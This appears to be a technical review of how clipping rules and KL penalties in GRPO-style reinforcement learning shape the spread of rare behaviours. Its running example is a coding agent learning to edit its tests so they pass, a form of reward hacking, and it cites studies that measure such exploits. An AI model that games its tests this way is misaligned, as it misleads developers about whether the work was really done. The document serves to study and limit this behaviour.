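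BandPO, which Li and colleagues propose, keeps a ceiling but lets each token's probability rise as far as a KL limit allows. The ceiling follows from the same formula as the earlier comparison with TRPO. At their recommended limit of 0.05, an edit token with probability 0.001 can reach 0.054 in one batch and pass 0.5 in five. BandPO is stricter than Clip-Higher for common tokens. A token that starts at 0.8 can rise only to about 0.905 under BandPO, while Clip-Higher sets no limit on it, but violations are no longer rare by the time their tokens are this common.

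They compared the rules on four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, averaging accuracy over three sets of competition problems. Clip-Higher scored two to three points higher than ordinary GRPO on three models and 0.7 points lower on the fourth. BandPO scored 0.8 to 3.1 points higher than Clip-Higher on all four.

Fan and colleagues removed the upper clip for rewarded tokens. They first tried setting ε_high to infinity in DAPO, but training became unstable after 80 steps and the size of the gradient reached 10¹³. Without a clip, the algorithm still multiplies each update by r, which can become very large if the token started out rare. If the edit token's probability went from 0.001 to 0.1 within a batch, the next update would be weighted 100 times as heavily as the first.

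Their method, UP, drops the multiplication. When the advantage A is positive, it maximizes A ln π, where π is the token's current probability. The old probability does not appear, so every push has weight A and there is no ceiling. UP keeps DAPO's clip for failed responses because removing it there too made training fail within 25 steps.

With a 14-billion-parameter model, UP reached a peak accuracy of 51.2% on AIME 2024, compared with 47.7% for DAPO. The policy's KL divergence from the reference model was about the same as with DAPO or slightly lower. This KL result is good evidence of stable training but weak evidence about a rare violation, because the violation's probability could rise tenfold from 0.001 and hardly change the KL divergence.

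For the edit token, the rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Highest probability after one batch, starting from 0.001 | Fewest batches to reach 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Clip at 1.2 | 0.0012 | 35 |
| Clip-Higher at 1.28 | 0.00128 | 26 |
| BandPO with a KL limit of 0.05 | 0.054 | 5 |
| CISPO or UP | No ceiling | No minimum |

Under CISPO and UP, a token's probability can grow slowly even with no ceiling, because the growth rate depends on other things, such as the learning rate and how many edits the batch contains.

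### Clipping the whole response

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, apply the clip to whole responses instead of single tokens. For a response of L tokens, their method, GSPO, uses the ratio

s = (π(response) / π_old(response))^(1/L),

which is the geometric mean of the token ratios. They set the bounds at 1 − 0.0003 and 1 + 0.0004. The upper margin looks 700 times tighter than Clip-Higher's 0.28, but it applies to an average over the whole response. A 1,000-token response can become 1.0004¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1.49 times as probable before it loses its gradient. The allowance grows with length, from 1.04 for 100 tokens to about 55 for 10,000.

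GSPO doesn't limit how the tokens share this increase. If the edit token accounted for all of it in a 1,000-token response, its probability could rise from 0.001 to 0.0015 after one batch and to 0.5 after 16 batches. For responses longer than about 620 tokens, GSPO can therefore let a single rare token's probability grow more per batch than Clip-Higher does, and a coding agent's responses may be much longer. If other tokens in the response became less likely, the edit token's probability could rise even more.

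GSPO can also be the stricter rule. If the ordinary wording of a response becomes 0.04% more likely per token, the response reaches its upper clip limit even if the edit token's probability hasn't changed. The clip then removes the gradient from every token, including the edit token. Zheng and colleagues found that GSPO clips a share of tokens about 100 times as large as GRPO does. Whether GSPO speeds up or slows down a violation depends on how the probability of the rest of the response changes, which can't be determined from the published bounds alone.

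In the comparison between GSPO and GRPO, GRPO used clipping bounds of 0.2 and 0.27, and both methods split each batch into four parts for separate gradient steps. With the same amount of computation, GSPO achieved higher training accuracy and better results on mathematics and programming benchmarks. It also worked without a stabilizing technique that GRPO needed on this model.

### Honest solutions get the same room

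Looser clipping rules also help honest solutions, which compete with the violation for reinforcement. Fan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with each rule and averaged its accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks. Ordinary GRPO scored 55.8%, CISPO 59.4%, GSPO 60.2% and the GRPO version of UP 61.3%.

If the violation and an honest solution both grow as fast as the upper clip allows, raising the clip only speeds both up. In the earlier example, where the violation starts at 0.05 and the honest solution at 0.001, the violation can reach a majority in 10 batches instead of 13, when the honest solution is still at only about 0.01.

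A higher ceiling can change the outcome if the clip doesn't control how fast honest attempts improve. In the earlier example, the honest pass rate rises by two points per batch and matches the violation's after 30 batches, and a ceiling of 1.2 limits the violation to 24% of responses by then. With a ceiling of 1.28, the violation could reach half of all responses by batch 26, when honest attempts pass only 82% of the time. The higher ceiling would keep the violation to 24% only if it also made honest attempts improve about 35% faster.

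CISPO reached the same accuracy as DAPO in half the steps, which shows that changing the clipping rule can speed up honest learning by more than that. But CISPO also puts no ceiling on the violation.

A higher upper clip doesn't always help rare honest solutions either. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on math problems it almost never solved, even in many attempts. Ordinary training eventually earned some reward on about 6% of them. Raising ε_high did not meaningfully increase the share of problems the model could solve, and the model's output became increasingly random. Their explanation is that a rare correct solution contains many unlikely tokens, and a few gradient steps make some of them, such as "Wait", more likely without doing the same for the whole solution.

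This result shows that a rare behavior won't necessarily become common just because it has room to grow, so a higher upper clip might do little for violations too. But an edit to the tests may depend on only one or two unlikely tokens, whose probabilities a few gradient steps can raise. If the explanation is right, a higher upper clip could help a simple violation spread more than it helps a long and difficult honest solution.

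### How much the ceiling matters beside other settings

Khalifa and colleagues found larger effects from the data a model saw before reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned models on 2,000 worked solutions, of which 5%, 10% or 20% contained exploits. For one 3-billion-parameter model, this share affected only how quickly the exploit rate rose, and the final rate was always around 80%. For two other models, it also affected the final rate, which leveled off at about 19% in one and 40% in the other with a 5% share, and at 45 to 52% with the larger shares. Llama 3.1 8B's exploit rate stayed near zero throughout training, even after fine-tuning on exploits.

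In the arithmetic above, by contrast, raising the ceiling from 1.2 to 1.28 reduces the number of batches by at most a quarter and doesn't change the eventual level of the violation unless honest attempts are catching up. Khalifa and colleagues did not vary the ceiling, so their runs don't compare the two effects.

The clip may also remove too little of the learning signal for its exact setting to matter much. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) used randomly assigned rewards to train models with and without clipping. They note that the clip usually affects fewer than 1% of tokens. For one 7-billion-parameter model, they calculated that the unclipped signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction made by the upper clip. This ratio is an average over all tokens, and the edit token could be among the few that the clip affects. Random rewards also favor no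 behavior over another, so these runs cannot show how quickly an exploit would grow.

Instability limits how far developers can loosen the upper clip. When Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model without clipping, its accuracy on a mathematics benchmark rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but the gradients exploded around step 150. This limit is unlikely to protect against violations, because a violation could become the dominant behavior long before training fails, and CISPO and UP loosen the upper clip without that kind of failure.

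### What the experiments measured

None of the experiments comparing Clip-Higher, CISPO, BandPO, UP and GSPO measured instruction violations. Most measured accuracy on mathematics problems, with some geometry and programming. DAPO checked final answers by rule because learned reward models are prone to reward hacking, and it converted the answers to integers to make checking reliable. A model has few ways to cheat on such a task, so the experiment could hardly have shown violations growing faster.

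MiniMax-M1's training was closer to the coding example. It included several thousand real software problems, rewarded mainly for passing tests, and CISPO placed no ceiling on rewarded tokens. However, on tasks with explicit constraints, a rule-based check rewarded responses that satisfied them. The MiniMax team monitored one exploit, in which the model wrote longer answers because the reward model scored them higher, and recalibrated the reward model when this appeared. The team also tested the two finished models on TAU-bench, where an agent must use tools while following a company's policies. The models scored 60% and 62% on airline tasks and 68% and 64% on retail tasks. Both were trained with CISPO, so we can't tell from these scores whether the clipping rule affected compliance.

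*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) measured unsafe shortcuts in small grid-world games, but its experiments varied an entropy bonus instead of the clip. An entropy bonus rewards the model for spreading out token probabilities. Small bonuses left the training curves indistinguishable from the main runs, and large ones broke the model's text generation. This suggests that encouraging more varied tokens does not necessarily change how often a model takes a shortcut, although the bonus acts on all tokens and a higher upper clip acts only on rewarded ones.

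The nearest published link between a weak clip and exploits comes from image generation. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey, describes reward hacking in this field as scores rising while images get worse, with artifacts, oversaturated colors and a monotonous style. One remedy it lists is GRPO-Guard, which normalizes the ratios to repair a failure of PPO's clip. If restoring the clip reduces this kind of hacking, a looser clip could plausibly increase it in language models too. But the hacking in image generation exploits flaws in a learned reward model and doesn't violate any instruction.

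## The case that clipping sets no firm limit

The minimum of 35 batches for a rare violation to take over, or 26 with Clip-Higher, holds only if no token's ratio ends a batch above its ceiling. The algorithm doesn't guarantee this. The clip has no effect when training takes one gradient step per batch, it doesn't bring back a ratio that has overshot, and it covers only tokens the model sampled. Even if the ceiling always held, it would limit growth only within each batch, so a violation could still reach any level over many batches.

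### One gradient step per batch

In on-policy training, every ratio is exactly 1 when the algorithm computes the gradient, so clipping has no effect. Such a run would be the same whether ε_high were 0.2, 0.28 or infinite.

The size of each step limits growth here. A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit. To raise the edit token's probability from 0.001 to 0.01, training has to raise its logit by about 2.3 relative to the others. Going from 0.001 to 0.5 takes an increase of 6.9, so the violation reaches half of all responses in 70 steps if each step adds 0.1, or in 14 if each adds 0.5. The clipped objective would not prevent a single step from adding 2.3, which would make the violation ten times as common.

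The learning rate largely determines how big the steps are. Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026) analyze AdamW, the standard optimizer for GRPO, in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning*. AdamW divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. If there is no KL penalty and the small constant AdamW adds for numerical stability is negligible, multiplying every reward by ten multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by ten, so the step stays the same. Under those conditions, a developer cannot slow a violation by scaling down the rewards. Lowering the learning rate would slow it, but would also slow everything else the model is learning.

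Rarity also slows growth, with or without clipping. The average update to a token's logit is proportional to the token's probability times its advantage. For the same advantage, the edit token's average update is 100 times smaller at a probability of 0.001 than at 0.1, because the token appears in 100 times fewer responses. Growth can therefore start slowly and speed up as the violation becomes common.

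On-policy training is practical. Fontana and colleagues note that GRPO-style algorithms converge even when the clip is inactive, and suggest that developers might leave the clip out. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) used on-policy GRPO with 256 new responses for each training step. In runs without any intervention, the model still learned to exploit a loophole that let it overwrite its tests.

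Developers often use one program to sample responses and another to compute gradients. Qi and colleagues found that the two can give different probabilities even with identical weights, and that the resulting ratios vary most for rare tokens. If the algorithm takes the old probability from the sampling program, the clip can act even on the first step. Suppose the sampling program gives the edit token a probability of 0.0008 and the training program gives it 0.001. The ratio is 1.25, so a clip at 1.2 removes the gradient although the policy hasn't changed. In another batch, the error could go the other way and let the token's probability rise further before the clip applies. These errors remove some updates more or less at random, which slows growth somewhat but doesn't cap it.

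### Overshooting the ceiling

When training takes several steps per batch, the clip can act from the second step on. *Are Deep Policy Gradient Algorithms Truly Policy Gradient Algorithms?* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) points out that the first step is the same with or without the clip, because all the ratios start at 1. If that step raises the edit token's logit by more than about 0.18, the ratio is already past 1.2.

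Suppose the first step raises the token's logit by 0.5. The ratio is then 1.65, and the clip removes the token's gradient for the rest of the batch but doesn't push its probability back down. The token can therefore finish the batch at a probability of about 0.00165, and the next batch's limit is 20% above that. If this happened in every batch, the violation would reach half of all responses in 14 batches instead of 35.

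*Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) adds a "rollback" to the clipping function, which pushes the policy back toward the old one once it has gone too far. It also uses a trust region instead of the ratio to decide when to clip. This second change would probably help a rare violation grow, because a trust region based on KL divergence lets a rare token's probability increase by much more than 20%.

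Momentum can keep moving a ratio after clipping removes its gradient. AdamW changes each weight in proportion to m/√v, where m is the running average of the gradient and v is the running average of its square. If clipping removes the whole gradient, then with typical settings each step multiplies m by 0.9 and √v by √0.95, so the weight change shrinks by only about 8% per step.

Fontana and colleagues calculate that the first step after the gradient vanishes is about 92% as large as the last step before it vanishes, and the fifth is about 66% as large. For ordinary gradient descent with momentum, the figures are 90% and 59%. They derived these figures from the optimizers' equations, not from a training run.

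Momentum could keep a violation growing after the ratio passes the ceiling. *DAPO* takes 16 steps per batch and uses a ceiling of 1.28. If each step would raise the edit token's logit by 0.05 without clipping, the ratio passes the ceiling at the fifth step. Momentum then raises it to about 1.8 over the other 11 steps, compared with about 2.2 without a clip. The clip slows the token's growth, but removes less than half of the growth beyond the ceiling.

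This example is simplified, because in a real batch the clip removes the gradients of only some tokens. The remaining gradients still enter m and v. If they hold v steady and don't otherwise affect the edit token, the ratio ends at about 1.75, nearly the same as in the example. The ratio could end lower if these gradients make test editing less likely. It could also end higher, because the tokens that follow the edit in a successful response still have gradients, and reinforcing those tokens may make the edit itself more likely, since all tokens share the same weights.

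Momentum also normally carries over between batches. Only 10% of a gradient enters the average in its own step, so most of its effect comes later. With one step per batch, a single successful edit could keep raising the edit token's probability for several batches, even if they contained no more edits.

### What researchers measured in simulated robots

Most measurements of overshoot come from simulated robots, PPO's original setting. Ilyas and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid and recorded the largest ratio in the data every 25 steps, which was consistently above the ceiling of 1 + ε. They also proved that the clipped objective has either a single optimum, the same one as without the clip, or infinitely many, only one of which lies inside the bounds. The objective is flat beyond the ceiling, so it provides no gradient to move a policy back once it gets there.

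In a 2020 follow-up, *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues again found that the largest ratios exceeded the ceiling, both in the training data and in held-out trajectories. They used an ε of 0.2 and ten passes over each batch. The average KL divergence between successive policies nevertheless stayed small. The 2018 paper had reported that a minimal version of PPO, without the usual implementation extras, failed to keep the average divergence within bounds. In the 2020 experiments, that version's divergence rose during training but stayed small by TRPO's standard.

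If a rare violation were growing quickly, one would expect a large maximum ratio alongside a small average divergence. However, a humanoid's movements are continuous, and the maximum over thousands of them shows only that some ratios overshoot. It can't be used to estimate how often a particular rare token's ratio would.

Whether the ratio stays within its bound seems to depend more on the number of training steps per batch than on the clip. In *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient*, Wang, Zhang and Gao (2025) trained a simulated one-legged robot. PPO with ten passes per batch kept violating the ratio bound, while PPO with one pass and an ordinary policy gradient method with no clip both stayed within it. Ten-pass PPO also earned the most reward, which the researchers attribute to better training of the network that estimates future rewards. GRPO has no such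 network, so that explanation doesn't apply to it, but the result about the bound may.

### Why most ratios may stay near 1 anyway

Defenders of the ceiling can reply that large overshoots are unusual. Liu agrees that clipping alone doesn't constrain the ratio, because every ratio from 1 + ε upward is equally good for a token whose advantage is always positive. But Liu lists several things that keep ratios moderate in practice. Each batch starts at a ratio of 1, and training changes it in limited steps. Updates from good and bad samples pass through the same network and partly restrain each other. Advantages are also noisy, so a choice that usually succeeds sometimes fails, which penalizes a ratio above 1 + ε.

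A KL penalty on distance from the previous policy also helps limit the ratio. Liu proves that with this penalty, the best ratio for a single choice lies within the clip's bounds, even if the choice's advantage never changes sign. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, the average ratio in a response also stayed within about 1% of 1 after 31 steps on the same batch.

For a rare violation, some of these protections are weak. Noise restrains the edit token only if the batch contains a failed edit, and a batch with eight edits that each pass 90% of the time has a 43% chance of containing no failures. With 16 responses per group, only about one group in 8,000 would contain two edits, so a failed edit would almost always have to act from another prompt, through the shared weights.

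The proofs for a single choice also leave out the constraint that the probabilities at each position must add up to 1. Liu shows that this constraint can make the clip "leaky", meaning the best ratio lies outside the usual bounds. Suppose a wrong test makes honest attempts always fail, and the edit token has a probability of 0.001 while the only alternative, an honest token, has 0.999. The objective improves as the honest token's probability falls, until its ratio reaches the lower clip at 0.8. The edit token then has a probability of about 0.2 and a ratio of about 200.

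Training is unlikely to get that far in one batch. The gradient from a token in a failed honest attempt raises the edit token's logit only in proportion to the edit token's own probability. When that probability is 0.001, this indirect push is about a thousandth as strong as the one that the clip removed. It matters more once the violation is common, but by then the upper clip does little to slow the violation's growth.

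The best point in the reply is that small steps keep growth slow, though clipping then has little to do with it. If a low learning rate raises the edit token's logit by only 0.05 per batch, the violation takes 139 batches to reach half of all responses, and the token's probability ratio never comes near a ceiling of 1.2. In that case the learning rate sets the speed, and raising the ceiling to 1.28 would change nothing.

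### Contexts that the batch leaves out

The algorithm computes ratios only for the tokens in the batch. If a step makes test editing more likely on a prompt where the model happened not to edit the tests, no ratio measures that increase.

This is the usual situation for a rare violation. With 16 responses per prompt, the chance that a group contains the edit token depends on its probability:

| Probability of an edit | Groups containing at least one edit |
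|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.6% |
| 0.01 | 15% |
| 0.1 | 81% |

If an edit has a probability of 0.001, about eight prompts in a batch with *DAPO*'s 512 would produce one. On the other 504, the edit token isn't sampled, so it has no ratio to clip and no ceiling on its probability. Clipping allows rare tokens the smallest absolute increase in probability, but it rarely applies to any given one because they are rarely sampled.

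How much this loosens the limit depends on how the model generalizes. If the same weights control test editing on every prompt, the edit token's probability may rise by about the same factor on all 512 prompts. Once the eight sampled edits pass their ceilings, their gradients disappear, which would also slow growth on the other prompts, even though the clip doesn't act on them directly.

The limit fails if training raises the probability of test editing more in some contexts than in the sampled ones. Training on eight edits could raise the edit token's probability by 20% on their own prompts while doubling it on a prompt where the model was already close to editing the tests. When that prompt next appears, the ratio is measured from the doubled probability and starts at 1. Engstrom and colleagues measured ratios above the ceiling on data that training did not use. That data came from the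 same robot doing the same task, however, so it is weak evidence about how far test editing spreads between programming problems.

### Small limits add up

Even if every token in every context stayed below its clipping ceiling, the constraint-breaking behavior could still become dominant, because the ceiling resets with every batch. A stricter ceiling would only increase the number of batches this takes.

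| Upper clip | Fewest batches from 0.001 to 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 1.28 | 26 |
| 1.2 | 35 |
| 1.1 | 66 |
| 1.05 | 128 |
| 1.01 | 625 |

A ceiling of 1.05 is far stricter than the common default, yet the violation could still reach a majority within the 208 batches of Xie and colleagues' mathematics runs. At 1.01, it would need more batches than many runs have, but that ceiling would slow the growth of rare legitimate solutions just as much.

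### How a KL penalty bounds the final level

A KL penalty against a fixed reference model doesn't reset with every batch, so it can bound the final level. The objective is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference, where β sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the policy that maximizes it. Setting the derivative with respect to each response's probability to zero, while keeping the total at 1, gives

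π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β).

At the optimum, each response's probability is its original probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. If two kinds of response differ in reward by Δr, the odds of the higher-reward kind relative to the other have risen by a factor of exp(Δr/β), and training for longer doesn't raise them further.

If a problem has a deliberately wrong test, and edits always pass while honest attempts always fail, Δr is 1. The share of edits at the optimum is then as follows.

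| β | Odds multiplied by | Share of edits, starting from 0.001 | Share of edits, starting from 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 490 million | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 96% | 69% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 13% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.7% | 0.07% |

The final violation rate is very sensitive to β. The violation dominates when β is 0.1 but appears in only about one response in eight when β is 0.2. Under a KL penalty, the starting probability also has a lasting effect. An instruction that makes the violation ten times rarer at the start lowers its final odds by a factor of ten, whereas under clipping the same instruction delays the point at which the violation dominates by 12 or 13 batches.

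*Rate or Fate?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by modeling how the share of bad responses changes when the reward is unreliable. Without a KL penalty, the bad responses in this model either disappear or take over completely. Any penalty, however small, gives them a stable share between 0 and 1, but that share can get arbitrarily close to 1 as β shrinks. A weak penalty therefore provides almost no practical protection, even though it sets a bound. At β = 0.001, the odds in the example above could rise by a factor of e¹⁰⁰⁰.

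When honest attempts sometimes pass, the bound depends on what the model can learn. In the running example, edits pass 90% of the time and honest attempts 30%. An optimal policy would raise the probability of every passing response by the same factor, including the honest ones, so the odds of an edit would rise by a factor of at most 3. But a model may be unable to tell which of its honest attempts will pass. If it can only choose between editing the tests and trying honestly, the relevant quantity is the 0.6 difference in pass rates, and β = 0.1 allows edits to reach 29%.

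*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this problem in general terms. If the model cannot represent the ideal spread of correct answers, a small β drives it toward a few outputs that reliably score well, because as β shrinks, any advantage in the pass rate eventually outweighs staying close to the original model. Test editing could easily be one of those outputs. The prediction is qualitative, so the paper doesn't give a value of β at which the collapse begins.

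The penalty for a shortcut can also be small. *ARMOR* (2026) points out that this form of KL divergence penalizes a policy for producing what the reference model rarely produces, but not for abandoning other good responses. A model can therefore settle on a narrow set of shortcuts with little penalty if the reference model already produces them. For a policy that edits the tests every time, the divergence is ln(1/0.001), or 6.9 nats, when the reference model edits them in 0.1% of its responses. It would be 2.3 nats if the reference model edited them in 10%.

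Raising β also limits honest solutions, because the same formula applies to them. At β = 0.2, a rare honest solution that starts at 0.001 can't exceed 13% either, even if it always passes and nothing else does. *ARMOR* tested a β of 1 as an extreme case and describes the result as a uniform penalty on all changes to the policy.

GRPO weakens the bound further because it computes advantages by dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation, which is at most 0.5 when rewards are 0 or 1. A reward gap of 1 therefore becomes an advantage gap of at least 2, and of about 4.1 in a group of 16 with one success. A nominal β of 0.2 then has the effect of 0.1 or less, so the violation on the problem with the wrong test could reach 96% or more instead of 13%.

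The bound also holds only if the reference policy stays fixed. *ARMOR* penalizes departures from the best-known policy and describes this as in line with practice in long training runs. If a developer replaces the reference with a newer policy, the penalty no longer counts earlier growth. With unnormalized rewards and β at 0.2, one replacement at the 13% level would let the violation reach 96%, since two increases in the odds by a factor of e⁵ equal one by e¹⁰.

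## The case that clipping acts mainly through entropy

Clipping can slow the growth of a violation most directly by limiting how fast the token that begins it becomes more likely. But clipping also changes the entropy of the model's output as a whole, which affects how often the model produces anything unusual, including violations it has not produced before. In a paper first posted in September 2025, Park and colleagues argue that the upper clip lowers entropy and the lower clip raises it, even when the rewards are random.

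### Where a change in entropy comes from

A token's surprise is −ln π, where π is its probability. The entropy at a given point in a response is the average surprise of the tokens the model might write next. Let u be a token's surprise minus that average, so that u is positive for rare tokens and negative for the most common one. After a small gradient step, the entropy at that point changes by approximately

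ηd × (E[A u] + p E[max(−A, 0) u | r < 1 − ε_low] − q E[max(A, 0) u | r > 1 + ε_high]).

Here η is the learning rate, d is how often responses reach this point, A is the advantage and r is the importance ratio. E is an average over tokens sampled from the current policy. p is the probability that such a token's ratio is below the lower clipping bound, and q is the probability that it is above the upper one.

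- E[A u] is the effect of the rewards without any clipping. Rewarding common tokens lowers entropy, and rewarding rare ones raises it.
- The term with p is the effect of the lower clip, which cancels the downward push on penalized tokens. If those tokens are rare, this keeps entropy higher.
- The term with q is the effect of the upper clip, which cancels the upward push on rewarded tokens. If those tokens are rare, this keeps entropy lower.

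This version of the formula applies to the natural policy gradient, an idealized method that measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities. For ordinary gradient steps, Park and colleagues derive the same three terms with a different weight in place of u.

If the rewards are random, a token's advantage doesn't depend on the token and is zero on average, so the reward term vanishes. At this level of approximation, any remaining change comes from clipping.

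### An example with three tokens

Suppose the coding agent has three possible next tokens.

| Next token | Probability | Surprise | u | Probability × u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the source file | 0.900 | 0.11 | −0.23 | −0.203 |
| Read the documentation | 0.099 | 2.31 | 1.98 | 0.196 |
| Edit the tests | 0.001 | 6.91 | 6.58 | 0.007 |

The entropy is 0.33 nats. If the rewards are random, so that each advantage is equally likely to be +1 or −1, the upward and downward pushes on each token cancel on average without a clip.

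Now suppose earlier steps on the same batch have raised the ratios of the two rarer tokens above 1.2. The upper clip removes their upward pushes and leaves the downward ones, so entropy changes by −½ × (0.196 + 0.007) × ηd, or about −0.10ηd. If the earlier steps had instead pushed both ratios below 0.8, the lower clip would remove only the downward pushes, and entropy would change by about +0.10ηd.

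The edit token is so rare that it accounts for only about 3% of either change. Entropy can therefore change a lot while the probability of a violation hardly changes.

These signs depend on the uneven probabilities. The leading token never reaches the upper clip, because a token that starts near 0.9 cannot rise by 20%. If all three tokens had a probability of one third, every u would be zero and clipping would have no first-order effect on entropy. If the leading token had risen from 0.5 to 0.7 within the batch, the upper clip would raise entropy by cancelling the push on a common token.

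### How often the condition holds

Park and colleagues prove the signs for positions where one token has a probability of at least 1 − δ₀. With both clips at 0.2, a small learning rate and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, their formula gives a δ₀ of about 0.013, so the leading token needs a probability of at least about 0.987.

They measured how common such positions are in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Before training, the leading token had a probability of at least 0.99 at 63% of positions. After 360 training steps, that share had risen to 86%. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model without this training, it was between 50% and 70%, depending on the problems.

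The condition therefore holds at most positions, but it fails where the model has a real choice between tokens, and a constraint violation could well begin there. The three-token example also fails the condition, yet its signs still match the prediction, which is possible because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

The proof also assumes that the policy has taken one gradient step from a single sampled token, which was the leading token. In a successful test edit, the sampled token is not the leading one. As long as the edit token is rare, its u is large and positive, so clipping the update that raises its probability should still lower entropy. This prediction comes from applying the formula to a case the theorem doesn't cover.

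A control experiment supports the idea that clipping's effect on entropy depends on the shape of the next-token probabilities. Park and colleagues trained a Qwen model with random initial weights, which make those probabilities almost uniform. The model's entropy varied by only about 0.00005 over 30 passes through the data, whichever clip they removed.

### What happened to entropy in training

The main random-reward runs trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, gave each response a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, and took 16 gradient steps on each batch. Entropy rose with only the lower clip but fell with both clips at 0.2, so the upper clip had the stronger effect. Entropy also fell under equal clips in small Llama and OLMo models, and when the random rewards came from other distributions.

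With real rewards, entropy fell even without an upper clip, because the rewards concentrate probability on successful responses. Compared with the ordinary run, entropy was higher without the upper clip and lower without the lower clip. Clipping therefore changes how much entropy falls, but the rewards would lower it anyway.

To isolate the effect of clipping under AdamW, Park and colleagues took one update and then made four copies of the model and the optimizer's state. They took the next update with no clip in one copy, only the upper clip in another, only the lower clip in a third, and both in the fourth. The upper clip lowered entropy by about 0.0015 nats, and the lower clip raised it by about 0.0006. Clipping can act in 15 steps of a 16-step batch, so the upper clip would lower entropy by about 0.02 nats per batch if every step had the same effect.

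They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on harder math problems, three times with each setting, and averaged the results over four benchmarks.

| Clip setting | Problems solved at least once in 32 attempts | Average accuracy per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Both clips at 0.2 | 53.5% | 38.0% |
| No upper clip | 58.5% | 38.2% |
| No lower clip | 50.2% | 35.6% |

Without the upper clip, the model was no more accurate per attempt, but its attempts were varied enough to solve more problems overall. The standard deviation between runs was under three points for the first two settings, so the gain is fairly convincing. It was almost five points without the lower clip, so that loss is less certain.

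Tightening the lower clip too much can make entropy run out of control. In a grid of 15 settings on a smaller model, this happened whenever ε_low was 0.1, whatever the upper clip.

### The updates that clipping removes

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *BAPO*, derived a related rule in October 2025. They approximate the change in entropy as

−η × Cov(ln π, A X),

where X is 1 for a token whose gradient the clip leaves in place and 0 for a token whose gradient it removes. The covariance is positive when training favors tokens that are already likely, and entropy then falls. This gives four cases.

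| Token | Rewarded | Penalized |
|---|---|---|
| Common | Lowers entropy | Raises entropy |
| Rare | Raises entropy | Lowers entropy |

In Xi and colleagues' runs, the tokens whose ratios had moved furthest from 1 were mostly rare. An upper clip at 1.2 therefore blocked most of the rewarded rare tokens, whose updates would have raised entropy. Raising the upper bound improved accuracy and reversed the decline in entropy, while lowering the lower bound reduced accuracy and made entropy collapse faster. Their method, BAPO, raises both bounds during training until rewarded tokens make up a set share of the objective, which includes more rewarded rare tokens in the update and excludes more penalized ones.

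A test edit that passes is a rare token that earns reward, so BAPO would include it in the update along with unusual but honest solutions. For that token, the entropy argument and the ceiling argument are effectively the same, since clipping the update both slows the violation and lowers entropy. Unlike the ceiling argument, the entropy argument also applies to prompts where the model hasn't yet sampled an edit, so the edit token has no ratio to clip.

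### The dispute over random rewards

If clipping favors tokens that are already likely, it should strengthen a model's habits even when the reward doesn't favor any particular response. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) reported an apparent example in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and rewarded each response at random with probability 0.5. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. Llama and OLMo models trained with random rewards gained little or got worse.

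Before training, the Qwen model wrote Python code as part of its reasoning in 65% of responses, although it had no way to run the code. After training on random rewards, that share rose to as much as 95.6%. Its answers were more often correct when they included code, which would explain why writing code more often raised accuracy.

The random rewards could not have favored code directly, because GRPO subtracts the group's average and so penalizes code as often as it rewards it. Shao and colleagues attributed the change to the upper clip. A token with probability 0.85 has a ceiling of 1.02, and since a probability cannot exceed 1, the clip never limits its increases. It does limit some increases for rarer tokens. They tested this explanation by disabling the clip, and also by changing the batch sizes so that each batch was used for only one gradient step. Over 650 steps, the runs without clipping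 did not reproduce the rise in code use and accuracy. However, other unclipped runs varied widely and sometimes improved by chance. The first version of the paper left the exact mechanism open, and the February 2026 revision names clipping bias as the explanation.

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same model, the same training problems and a clip of 0.2, and got a different result. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. Entropy fell steadily in the clipped runs and rose in the unclipped ones. They concluded that clipping lowers entropy but provides no useful learning signal, and that lower entropy doesn't by itself improve accuracy.

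They attribute the rise in entropy without a clip to a smaller, second-order effect of random rewards. With two possible tokens, entropy rises on average if the more likely token has a probability above 0.824 and falls otherwise. It would therefore rise on average at a position where the model almost never edits the tests.

The 17-to-1 ratio between the unclipped signal and the upper clip's correction is weaker evidence that clipping acts mainly through entropy than it looks, because a consistent bias adds up over many responses while random pushes largely cancel. If the ratio were exactly 17 and the bias always pointed the same way, the accumulated bias would match the accumulated noise after about 289 (17²) independent responses.

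Chen and colleagues attribute the gains to the strength of the model instead. A random reward reinforces fewer wrong answers when the model is usually right. In line with this, a stronger Llama model improved under random rewards, while a smaller Qwen math model did not. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder problems, its accuracy fluctuated without improving.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that GRPO with random rewards raised accuracy with one random seed and lowered it with another, while accuracy stayed flat under two methods without clipping. In a simple choice between two equally good options, GRPO drifted toward whichever was more likely at the start. These results support Shao and colleagues on the direction of the bias, but not on a reliable gain in accuracy.

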